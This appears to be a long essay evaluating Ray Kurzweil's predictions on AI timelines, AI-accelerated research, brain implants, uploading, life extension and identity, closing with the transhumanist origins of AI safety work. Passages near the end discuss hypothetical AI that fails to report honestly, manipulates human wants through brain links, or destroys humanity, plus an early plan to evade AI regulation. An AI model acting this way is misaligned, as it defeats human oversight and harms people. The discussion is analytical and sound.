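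1. Three judges each chat by text with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of conversation.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.
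4. A full session includes at least three such trials.

The computer has to meet both conditions. It may invent a childhood, since nobody has to tell the truth. The people may not get help from outside computers or implants. The rules don't specify how many of the three trials the computer must win, which could matter because even a real person might rank low in one trial by bad luck. A three-member committee, with one seat for each man or his nominee, chooses the judges and settles the details.

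These conditions are much harder than those of any test a machine is known to have passed. In 2014 the organisers of one event declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed their test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the chatbot himself, found it lacking and didn't claim the money. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a convincing one.

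The best-known recent experiment is much more impressive. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular humanlike character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. It did much worse without that instruction, so the result depended on acting as well as intelligence. Judges also have less chance to catch a contradiction in five minutes than in two hours.

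Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus about the Kapor bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. They gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, though that estimate is now more than a year old.

Even a clear win in the bet would not settle whether AI had reached human level. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide many of its abilities to pass as human, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. A machine could therefore lose the bet by failing to hide its abilities, even if it was better than people at most intellectual work. A machine that won might still be unable to do a job that takes a month.

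### Is 2029 still early?

In late 2026 the abilities of AI systems are very uneven by human standards. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computation, open since the late 1970s. Almost no human mathematician could have done this. The same month, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered.

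Human-level AI has arguably arrived ahead of Kurzweil's deadline if it means matching an ordinary educated person in conversation and on most short tasks. But Kurzweil described a machine with the full range of human intelligence, which is closer to being able to replace a competent professional in any desk job. AI can't yet do that, and only three years remain.

Expert opinion has moved much closer to Kurzweil's forecasts. In his 2024 book, he cites a 2018 survey in which AI researchers put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. Metaculus forecasters moved their estimates from the 2040s and 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and at one point to 2026. Kurzweil also recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought machines were at least two decades away from describing the content of an image, but Google showed a system that could do it the following month.

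In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. By these estimates, Kurzweil's date is about right or slightly late. Both men are unusually well informed about what is coming, but they lead a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon.

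A panel gave much later dates when the Forecasting Research Institute asked it in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, answered 2047. Part of the gap comes from the question, since AI must meet this standard in even the hardest occupation, and the 90th percentile is well above an average worker. But the definition can't explain the whole gap, because a system with Hassabis's full range of abilities, running at computer speed, ought to reach the panel's milestone fairly soon afterwards.

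Kurzweil deserves real credit for his forecast of human-level AI. He has kept the same date since 1999, when many people in the field thought such AI would never come, and that date now falls within the range that serious forecasters defend. His poor record on virtual reality and nanotubes is a reason to be wary of his other dates, but it matters little for this one because there is now more direct evidence.

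### Does AI speed up AI research?

For a long time, the evidence for the feedback loop behind Kurzweil's law was indirect. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measured something close to that loop at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks examining unpublished data and interviewing staff there. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

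The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding, published on 5 November, that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. After allowing for other sources of error, METR put the true speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times.

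The index may overstate the acceleration, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check and models may be improving less at other things. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, notes that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for lasting acceleration also depends on the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

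In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave a much higher number, estimating that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and had warned that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

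The two figures can also both be roughly right. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that much faster coding doesn't necessarily make research much faster overall, because other parts of the work become the bottleneck. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times faster, for example, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time, the overall speed-up would be 2.2 times. Nordhaus made the same point about the economy as a whole.

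For now, people still do the work that AI can't speed up. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. If that changes, *p*, the share of the work that AI can speed up, moves towards 1 and the limit on the speed-up disappears. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

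METR's result supports Kurzweil's idea that progress accelerates, but not his formula for it. In his 2005 formula, the percentage growth rate of computing per dollar takes about 57 years to double. METR estimates that the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark scores doubled in about one year. These are different quantities, and one year at one company is a very short record. Still, acceleration of that kind would be much closer to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil's smooth curve. It would also make his 2045 date a poor guide, since progress would either run far ahead of the curve or stall at a bottleneck that the curve doesn't include.

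### Why the world may change more slowly than the models

Kurzweil tends to assume that people will soon adopt a technology once it is good enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories. Better dynamos would not have removed the delay, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around electric power.

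Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will be transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive. They call the opposite view, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, "technological determinism". Kurzweil's picture of the 2030s fits that description well.

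Kurzweil's record gives some support to the view that adoption depends on more than the technology itself. Remote meetings became widespread only during the pandemic, and millions of people in France were booking tickets and exchanging messages on Minitel terminals in the 1980s while similar services struggled in the United States. But Kurzweil can point to smartphones and social media, which went from almost no users to a majority of the world's population in less than twenty years. A person can start using an app in an afternoon without asking anyone, whereas a hospital that wants to use a new treatment needs trials, regulatory approval, trained staff and someone to pay.

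AI could shorten some of those steps, for instance by designing better trials or doing the paperwork, and an AI-run company might not need to reorganise. But faster thinking can't shorten all of them, because finding out whether a treatment is safe after ten years takes close to ten years unless researchers find a reliable earlier sign. Kurzweil's forecasts for implants and ageing therefore depend on testing in patients as well as on the computers, data and money that were enough for his forecast about conversation and reasoning.

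## Could people merge with machines and remain themselves?

Kurzweil expects people to stop dying of old age from about 2032, to link their brains to computers later in the 2030s, and to make digital copies of themselves in the early 2040s. There are now enough results from brain implants and treatments for ageing to show how much work remains. Copying a person is much further off. All three also raise the question of whether the person afterwards would be the same one as before, which no clinical trial can answer.

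### What brain implants can do now

A brain–computer interface records signals from neurons, and software turns them into commands. Elon Musk founded the best-known company in the field, Neuralink, in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about where he wants a computer cursor to go, the software moves it there.

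Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that Neuralink had more than 30 participants by late November 2026. US regulators had just approved its pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial's participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. TechRadar's *Neuralink's brain-computer interface chip is progressing to an FDA-approved trial* reports that one implant, used to move a robotic glove, is already on sale in China.

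Engineers measure the speed of these links in bits per second. Choosing one square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits, so picking the right square every second gives ten bits per second, about what an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one Neuralink participant beat this speed within a week, and that participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The academic group BrainGate had two paralysed people type in a similar way, with a top speed of 22 words a minute and 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). These results are wonderful for people who can barely move or speak, but they bring a paralysed person up to roughly ordinary speed, and Kurzweil wants to go far beyond that.

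Extra electrodes haven't raised the top cursor speed much so far. Each Neuralink implant has 1,024, but ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* records that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second with only 15% of his working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk's estimate that the second patient had roughly 400 working electrodes. Neuralink had changed its methods after some of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of place, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports better signals in 18 of the 20 later participants. Yet the company's best published cursor speed is only a little above ten bits per second. The comparison is rough, because the patients differ and the test only measures pointing.

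Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, draws on a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. They found that people type, speak and solve Rubik's cubes at about ten bits per second, counting only the choices that affect the outcome. A skilled solver decides a few times a second which face to turn, then carries out each turn with practised finger movements. If that is right, our hands aren't delaying a large number of finished thoughts. A better brain-computer link would reduce errors and effort, but the user would still have to form each intention and confirm that the decoded words are what they want to say. Jiang allows that people might form plans faster internally, since everyone in these studies acted through an ordinary body.

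The fastest brain-computer link on record is consistent with this explanation. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second, about five times the company's figure for transcribed speech. Paradromics engineers played musical tones to sheep and identified the tones from signals in the auditory cortex. So the hardware can carry far more than ten bits per second, but the sheep were only listening, and nobody has shown that a person can choose at that rate.

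### What a merger would need

Kurzweil wants to add layers to the neocortex, so that some of a person's thinking happens in the cloud. The closest natural example of such a link between brain and cloud is the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. After surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, some patients behaved in experiments as if each half of the brain had its own awareness, though researchers still dispute what this means.

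If a single mind needs a link with as many channels as the corpus callosum, 1,024 electrodes fall short by a factor of about 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, the link would take more than 120 years. Engineers would have to double the number every eight months to have it by 2038. A clever design might need fewer channels, but the link would also have to write signals into the brain, and all the results above come from reading them.

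Kurzweil, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, expects people to merge with machines using blood-cell-sized nanobots that will enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s. This route makes sense because nearly every neuron lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary. But capillaries are only about as wide as a red blood cell, so a nanobot that size would block the flow if it stopped beside a neuron. Heat would also be a problem, since a billion nanobots using a millionth of a watt each would give off a kilowatt, fifty times as much as the brain. Smaller devices that use less power wouldn't break any law of physics, but nobody has built them.

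In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup seeking a simpler way to connect to the brain without surgery. Users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to read and stimulate neurons (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The company is testing parts of the idea in mice, but the cap it showed was a mock-up that didn't work.

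Kurzweil gave his current dates for merging with AI in April 2026 at HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) reports him saying that brains and AI would blend in the early 2030s until people found it hard to tell where a thought came from, and that AI would enter the brain without surgery in the middle or late 2030s. Neuralink took ten years from its founding to reach a pivotal trial for people with a fatal disease. Healthy people have more to lose from an implant and less to gain, so regulators will probably want stronger evidence before allowing them to have one.

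A link in the late 2030s would also make Kurzweil's date for the Singularity harder to meet. If a link in 2032 leads to a millionfold expansion in 2045, after thirteen years of growth, then a link in 2037 would lead to the same expansion in about 2050.

### Copying a brain

Uploading means copying a person's mind to a computer by reproducing the working structure of the brain. With today's methods, it would go roughly like this:

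1. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes.
2. Software traces every neuron through the slices and finds the synapses, the points where neurons connect.
3. Researchers work out how each neuron and each synapse behaves.
4. A computer runs the resulting model, with a real or simulated body to give it senses and movement.

Researchers have made rapid progress with slicing and tracing:

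| Tissue | Year of the map | Size | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | about 139,000 neurons | about 50 million |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | about 57,000 cells | about 150 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | about 200,000 cells | about 520 million |
| Human, whole brain | none | about 86 billion neurons | about 10¹⁴ |

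The human sample alone produced 1.4 petabytes of images. A whole brain, more than a million times larger, would produce well over a billion terabytes. Most of that detail is probably irrelevant to the mind. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound on the brain's capacity, calculated by multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by about five bits each. This comes to some 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. But it is hard to know which tiny part of the scan to keep. And if some memories depend on molecules the microscope can't detect, the scan won't contain those memories.

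A wiring map shows which neurons connect and, from the size of each synapse, roughly how strongly. It mostly leaves out which receptors and ion channels each neuron has, how chemicals such as dopamine change the behaviour of whole circuits, and how learning alters synapses. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated a roundworm's neurons one at a time, recorded the others, and found that signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch.

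Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's brain in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that real flies use to start feeding. So wiring can explain some simple behaviour even without the missing details, though the model doesn't simulate learning or hunger.

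In 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built the simulation from general data about mouse brains, so it holds no particular mouse's memories, whereas an upload would have to reproduce one particular person.

The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. Nectome works on preserving brains, in the hope that someone will later learn how to upload them. Kurzweil has made a much simpler kind of copy, a chatbot that answers questions using only what his late father wrote down.

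### Living until the technology arrives

Anyone who hopes to merge or upload has to live long enough to do it. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. De Grey (2004) made an early case for the idea in *Escape Velocity*. Like Leon Kass, a bioethicist who opposes enhancement, he expected modest success against ageing to lead to much greater success. The first treatments would only have to keep patients alive until better ones arrived.

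Kurzweil says that people who look after their health already get back about four months a year, and that they will get back a full year by 2032. In 2016 he expected this from 2029. He also says that the risk of dying will then stop rising with age, which gives the claim an exact meaning. In adults, the yearly risk of death doubles with about every eight years of age. If medicine also lowers the risk at every age by a steady percentage each year, the risk at age *x* in year *t* is

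*μ*(*x*, *t*) = *A*e^(*bx* − *rt*)

Here *b* is about 0.087, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age, and *r* is the rate at which medicine reduces that risk. As a person ages, their risk grows at the rate *b* − *r*. Escape velocity is reached when *r* = *b*, which requires death rates at every age to halve every eight years. In long-lived countries, death rates among older people have typically fallen by 1% or 2% a year, which halves them in 35 to 70 years.

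By the same formula, death rates would have to fall by about 3% a year for people to regain four months of life expectancy each year. Kurzweil's claim is about careful people, so national averages can't refute it, but he gives no data for those people. Some of the gain can also be an illusion. A 65-year-old with 19 years left on average who reaches 66 has about 18¼ years left, not 18, because they weren't among those who died that year. People would still die even if their risk of death stopped rising with age. A 75-year-old whose risk stayed at 3% a year would live another 33 years on average.

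S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues make the case against in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall from 1990 to 2019 across the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that in 1990 he had predicted a slowdown. The maximum lifespan had not changed, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), so deaths are bunching together at high ages. Olshansky's team expects at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100, figures that sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* also reports. Saving a baby from infection adds decades to a life, while saving a 90-year-old from heart disease usually adds only a few years before they die of something else.

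Supporters of life extension reply that these trends reflect medicine that never treated ageing itself. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that treatments aimed at the causes of ageing should do much better, though none is yet in wide use. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) points out that drugs, restricted diets and genetic changes extend the maximum lifespan of laboratory animals. This is a fair reply, and Olshansky's team allow for it, since their conclusion applies unless doctors can markedly slow biological ageing.

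So far there is little evidence that doctors can. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* describes a first human trial of partial reprogramming, which uses three genes to make old cells behave like younger ones. The trial is planned for 2026 and targets damaged nerves in the eye. Doing the same throughout the body is much harder, and *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that it is possible without serious side effects. Kurzweil expects trials on "simulated humans" to save time by 2030. But researchers would first have to check the simulations against real people, and for ageing that takes years. Radical life extension may well come this century, but it is very unlikely by 2032.

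### Is the enhanced person still you?

Suppose a machine scans your brain without harming it and builds a working copy, which Kurzweil calls You 2. You 2 remembers your childhood and insists that it is you. But you are still in the room, and you wouldn't agree to die just because You 2 would live on. So You 2 seems to be someone else. Now suppose surgeons instead replace your brain a little at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, and you feel no different after each operation. You seem to survive them all, yet your brain ends up exactly like You 2's.

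Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern that continues through time, much as a body keeps its form while its atoms are replaced. On this view, a person whose brain is gradually replaced by machinery remains the same person, while a copy of that brain is someone new. The view is reasonable, but it implies that two identical brains can belong to different people only because of how each was made.

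The philosopher David Chalmers also prefers gradual replacement, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He had argued in 1995 that consciousness would survive it:

1. Imagine that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did.
2. You go on saying and judging the same things, because the chips pass on the same signals.
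3. If your consciousness disappears, it must either vanish when one particular neuron goes or fade slowly.
4. One neuron makes too little difference for it to vanish all at once.
5. If it fades, at some stage you have only a dim experience of red while sincerely judging it to be vivid, although your reasoning is in perfect order.
6. That is hard to believe too, so your consciousness probably remains.

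A critic can object to step 5 because people make mistakes about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind. But their reasoning about their condition is plainly impaired, while yours is not. The argument is fairly persuasive if the replacements are perfect.

This argument doesn't cover enhancement, though. A chip that does exactly what a neuron did doesn't make anyone smarter, and once the new parts change what you think, step 2 no longer holds. The philosopher Susan Schneider sees the danger here. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her warning that even if chips can support consciousness, "the person who remains may not even be you" after too many changes. People who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. No one could check afterwards, because whoever wakes up will have your memories and report that everything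 went well.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that survival in this strict sense matters less than it seems. Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and that both people wake up with your memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you. Strictly, then, you haven't survived. But if only one transplant had worked, you would have survived, and it would be odd to call the operation a failure because the second one worked too. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connection, meaning the memories, intentions and traits that carry over.

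The psychological connection between you and your later self comes in degrees. If each year of enhancement keeps 90% of the links, fewer than half remain after seven years and about 4% after thirty. Each year's person is closely tied to the previous year's, but the last has little in common with the first. For Parfit, there is no further fact about whether the last person is really you, only a decision about how much you care what happens to them. Ordinary life has a similar effect, since few people of 80 have much in common with themselves at five. Enhancement might preserve more than ordinary aging does if it adds abilities and keeps old memories from fading, but it becomes more like death if it rewrites what a person wants.

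Fortune quotes Kurzweil in 2026 as still defining humans by their drive to expand. That definition concerns whether humanity continues, so it can't reassure a particular patient about their own survival. Schneider's warning is a good reason for anyone considering enhancement to go slowly and prefer changes that doctors can undo. Parfit's view makes copying attractive, but anyone who rejects it should not expect a copy to keep them alive.

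### Merger as a defence against superintelligence

Some people in the AI industry have proposed merging with machines as a way to survive superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Altman argued for it in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He wrote that humanity could either work out how to merge successfully or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it is better for everyone to be on one team. In 2026 he helped launch a brain-interface company, Merge Labs.

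Musk's case for Neuralink is similar. McBride (2023), in *マスク氏率いる脳インプラント会社、ヒト試験実施で米ＦＤＡの承認*, reports his theory that implants could eventually help people keep up with AI. Musk thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people exchange information with computers through fingers and screens. But nearly all the slowness is in what we send, not what we receive. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* estimates that our senses already take in about 10⁹ bits per second, and Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are limited less by the rate at which data arrives than by the brain's ability to make sense of it, which a faster connection would not improve.

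Altman also used "merge" very loosely. The Nation notes that he counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as merging, and that he wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". In this sense, the merge has begun. But being friends with a chatbot gives the user no control over it, so the safety argument for merging requires a much closer connection between person and machine.

Even a close merger between people and machines wouldn't settle whose aims win, because people would bring their conflicting aims into it. The Nation asks who would be allowed to join and who would own the computers that digital minds run on. The result might be conflict between people who merged and everyone else. A hostile AI could also use a direct link to people's brains to influence what they want.

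Speed is a deeper problem. By Kurzweil's own figures, neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and computers at several billion. A merged mind whose biological part has to approve every decision will be slower than an AI with no human attached, but if the artificial part can act alone, the biological part can only watch. Something similar happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person working with a program could beat the program alone, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

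The slow biological part of a merged mind can still be in charge of the fast artificial part, much as a ship's captain gives few orders and leaves the engines to run at their own speed. At ten bits per second, a person's choices can add up to about 70 kilobytes in a waking day, which is plenty for setting goals. But the fast part must follow orders and report honestly on what it is doing. Getting an AI to do that is the original safety problem, and connecting the AI to a brain doesn't solve it. Kurzweil would say that the artificial part is also you, so it needs no supervision. That assumes it has inherited your values, which someone would still have to ensure.

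The order of events may make the proposal irrelevant. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it, and the nanobots to arrive in the late 2030s. By his dates, people will spend most of a decade alongside AI more intelligent than they are before they can merge with it. The AI might speed up work on the link, but people would have to trust it to design devices that go inside their brains. They would therefore need to make AI safe by some other means first, and a safe AI might then help them merge.

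## How did concern about dangerous AI grow out of transhumanism?

The first organisation to work on making superintelligent machines safe came out of the transhumanist movement, and its founders had originally wanted to build such machines as fast as possible. Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of the danger much earlier, but neither started a research programme on it.

### The extropian mailing list

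Max More and a fellow philosophy student, Tom Bell, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. The magazine and its mailing list attracted people who treated posthuman life as an engineering problem and liked to work out its consequences. In 1994, for instance, Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, predicted in the magazine that wages would fall steeply once employers could copy a worker whose mind had been uploaded to a computer. Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in the mailing list in the 1990s and went on to write about the dangers of AI.

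Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message, he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library, reading that history would pass beyond human understanding, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. At 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a post to the extropian list. Its theme was that nobody can comprehend beings smarter than humans, and it offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had adopted Vinge's idea that the future would become incomprehensible, but not his concern about whether people could guide events so as to survive.

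Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". The "or" means that these successors could be either enhanced people or newly built machines. Anyone who sees the two as equally good has little reason to ask what goals the machines will have.

### A plan for 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a way to reach the Singularity by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Programmers would write a "seed AI" that was less intelligent than a person at first but could redesign itself, and it would improve until it could decide what to do next. Volunteers would develop the core as open-source software. Companies would then pay for further work because AI would make programming cheaper. That market did appear, but about twenty years later.

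Yudkowsky wanted to build a superhuman mind quickly because he feared nanotechnology, which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted the mind in place first, with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. If governments did try to regulate AI, he wrote, the project should oppose the rules, or evade them if they passed.

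In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a strategy update from early 2024, MIRI explains that the founders wanted to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral.

The assumption began to weaken almost immediately. Foresight Institute's 2001 notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* still gives the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as building the seed AI that becomes the first superhuman mind. But it also lists "Friendly AI", the design of goals that would make an AI benevolent, among the subjects the institute studied. Yudkowsky discussed such questions on SL4, a mailing list he named after the highest of the "shock levels" by which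 he ranked people's readiness for strange futures. By 2004 the institute had changed its mind about safety, but it still embraced the goal of becoming posthuman. Its newsletter from that year, *The SIAI Voice*, which is in the SL4 archive, lists brain–computer interfaces and biological augmentation alongside AI as ways to create smarter-than-human intelligence.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

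In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay from 2008, Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument that had convinced him in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, all outcomes are equally good, so this possibility can't favour one action over another.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
4. People have argued about the meaning of life for millennia without settling it, so we need a superintelligence to find it.
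5. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must be claiming either that this would be right or that nothing is right.

Step 2 is sound. Let *p* be the probability that life has no meaning, *c* the value every outcome then has, and *U*(*a*) the expected value of action *a* if life does have a meaning. The expected value of *a* is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*U*(*a*). Since *pc* is the same for every action, it can't change which one is best.

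Step 5 leaves out the obvious danger that the machine would wipe out humanity even though doing so would be wrong. Yudkowsky had missed this because he assumed that any mind that worked out what is right would necessarily do it. But a thief can know that stealing is wrong and still steal. Likewise, a machine might learn human morality to predict what people will do, and never use it to choose its own actions.

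*My Naturalistic Awakening*, from the same series, describes how he gave up the assumption. He was trying to write a story about a device that forces particular outcomes without thinking. Natural selection and human intelligence also produce very unlikely results, so he now had three examples of what he calls an optimisation process. He defines this as a process that narrows the future to a small range of possible outcomes, but the definition doesn't specify which ones.

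An idealised machine of this kind chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the machine's estimate of how likely the action is to produce each one, and *U* scores the outcomes. Its intelligence lies in estimating *P* well and searching through actions efficiently. Someone could replace *U* and leave the rest alone, much as a route planner can use the same map to find the fastest road or the prettiest. Yudkowsky looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have killed everyone and turned all the matter it could reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

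This is a good argument against relying on intelligence to produce benevolence, but it gives much less reason to expect hostility. The formula describes a machine whose goal is a separate part that a designer can swap, whereas a neural network might learn its aims and its knowledge together during training. Nobody in 2003 could have known how well such training usually turns out.

Yudkowsky says he is no longer sure of the order of these events or even the year. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the whole change to roughly 2000–2003. Those dates fit *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which Yudkowsky already asks whether an AI will be helpful or hostile. He says that at that stage he still saw building in friendliness as just a precaution.

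*Beyond the Reach of God* traces Yudkowsky's error to a reluctance to accept that things could turn out wrong. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because fear of extinction runs throughout his plan of 2000. He could easily imagine people destroying the world with nanotechnology, but had more trouble imagining that the machine he wanted as a rescuer might do it.

### Disasters that leave everyone alive

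While Yudkowsky was changing his mind about AI, Bostrom was working out how to classify the worst things that could happen. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divides such disasters into four kinds:

| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
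|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunch | People live on but can never become posthuman | A stable world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise but achieve very little of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded person takes over the world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Competition eliminates minds that spend resources on play |

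Three of Bostrom's four categories of existential risk refer to posthumanity. If ten billion people lived comfortably forever with today's technology, he would count this as a "crunch", which is an existential risk just as extinction is. A world war with conventional weapons, however terrible, would not be an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover.

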